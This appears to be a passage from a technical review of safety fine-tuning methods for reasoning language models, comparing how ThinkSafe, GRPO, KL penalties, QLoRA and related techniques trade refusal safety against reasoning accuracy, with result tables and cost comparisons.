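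Removing the chain of thought from ThinkSafe's refusals, but not from the harmless examples, also hurt performance. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning average fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and its safety score worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%. In Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning fell by two points but safety improved slightly.

### Reinforcement learning and on-policy training

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but the model generates new ones as it changes, which is called on-policy training. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO, using rewards for safety and correct format, and with on-policy self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a frozen copy instructed to refuse supplies target probabilities for each token.

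They also tested a KL penalty on harmless prompts. It penalises the trained model when its next-token probabilities differ from the original model's, measured along the original model's own answers to these prompts. This preserves more information than training on the answers alone, because it covers the probabilities of every token the original model might have chosen. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B.

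| Training | Safety score (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with KL penalty | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| on-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

None of these methods caused a clear loss of reasoning. The differences in that column are small enough to be noise, since one of the four benchmarks has only 30 problems. The KL penalty improved safety as well as reasoning, unlike the penalty in Niu and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models and training methods, but the contrast fits the view that a penalty works better on prompts where the developer wants no change.

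Training on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee that its abilities survive. GRPO without a KL penalty did substantial damage in Niu and colleagues' experiments, and VibeThinker-3B lost five points in maths in a GRPO run by Latif and colleagues. Lee and colleagues avoided such a loss in a GRPO run that included harmless prompts and a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour. They tested only one model, with 0.6 billion parameters, so their result shows that safety training by reinforcement learning can preserve a model's abilities, but not that it usually does.

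### Why the text may protect the weights

A change of text can preserve reasoning by changing what happens to the weights. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the next token in a training example, the gradient on that token's score, the number from which the model computes its probability, has size

$$\left|\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z}\right|=1-p,$$

where $z$ is the score. Familiar text therefore gives a weaker push. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. On Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1.55 for ThinkSafe's examples and 7.35 for STAR-1's. If all the tokens in each set were equally predictable, the probabilities would be 0.65 and 0.14, and the push per token would be about 2.4 times as strong for STAR-1.

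Self-generated text may help partly by making the update smaller, as weight averaging and KL penalties do. Comparing how far the weights move under each dataset would test this. If the distances were equal and reasoning still differed, the update from self-generated text would have to be in a less harmful direction.

One experiment in the distribution-refinement paper trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with and without rewriting the text, using either full fine-tuning or QLoRA, which restricts how the weights can change. Each cell gives average reasoning accuracy, then the average share of safe answers.

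| Text | Full fine-tuning | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| original | 18.5 / 99.5 | 58.0 / 38.3 |
| rewritten | 48.7 / 96.3 | 59.2 / 98.7 |

Rewriting the training text alone left a loss of 9.1 points, and adding the low-rank restriction removed it. Restricting the weights can therefore still help when the text has been improved. The QLoRA runs also used a lower learning rate and more passes through the data, so the low rank may not explain the whole improvement. The result for QLoRA with the original text needs checking, because five of its eight reported scores on individual reasoning and safety tests are identical to the untrained model's.

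The distribution-refinement paper's review of earlier work describes RPSA, a method that Chen, Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 for freezing reasoning-critical parameters during safety training. RPSA identifies these parameters using the diagonal of the Fisher information. The paper doesn't test RPSA, so it doesn't show whether freezing the parameters works better than rewriting the data, or whether combining the two helps further.

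### What each method requires

The methods also differ in what a developer has to supply. The added times in the table below come from different experiments and, unless noted, are relative to the same training without the method.

| Method | Extra data | Added time | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| data mixing | 10,000 general examples | 125% | type and share of general data |
| weight averaging | none | almost none | weight given to each model |
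| KL penalty in GRPO | none | 34–37% per step | strength of penalty |
| NSPO | 1,000 general examples | 5–8% per step | eigenvalue threshold |
| OGPSA | 400 reference examples | 61% | reference sets, refresh interval |
| DGR | none | one rewriting pass | prompts and filters |
| ThinkSafe | harmless prompts without answers | 0.45 hours to generate data, before 2.6 hours of training | refusal instruction, safety classifier |

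Projection can be faster than the methods it replaces. NSPO's training steps took about a fifth less time than those of GRPO with a KL penalty, and OGPSA's supervised training took about 28% less time than data mixing. Weight averaging takes so little compute that a developer could try several values of $a$ on a finished model before considering other methods.

DGR and ThinkSafe need no gradients or activations for their protective step, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model through an online service could use them as long as the service shows the full chain of thought. Locating and freezing parameters, by contrast, requires access to the weights. Lee and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe may fail on a base model that has never had safety training, because an instruction to refuse can only draw out safety reasoning the model can already produce.
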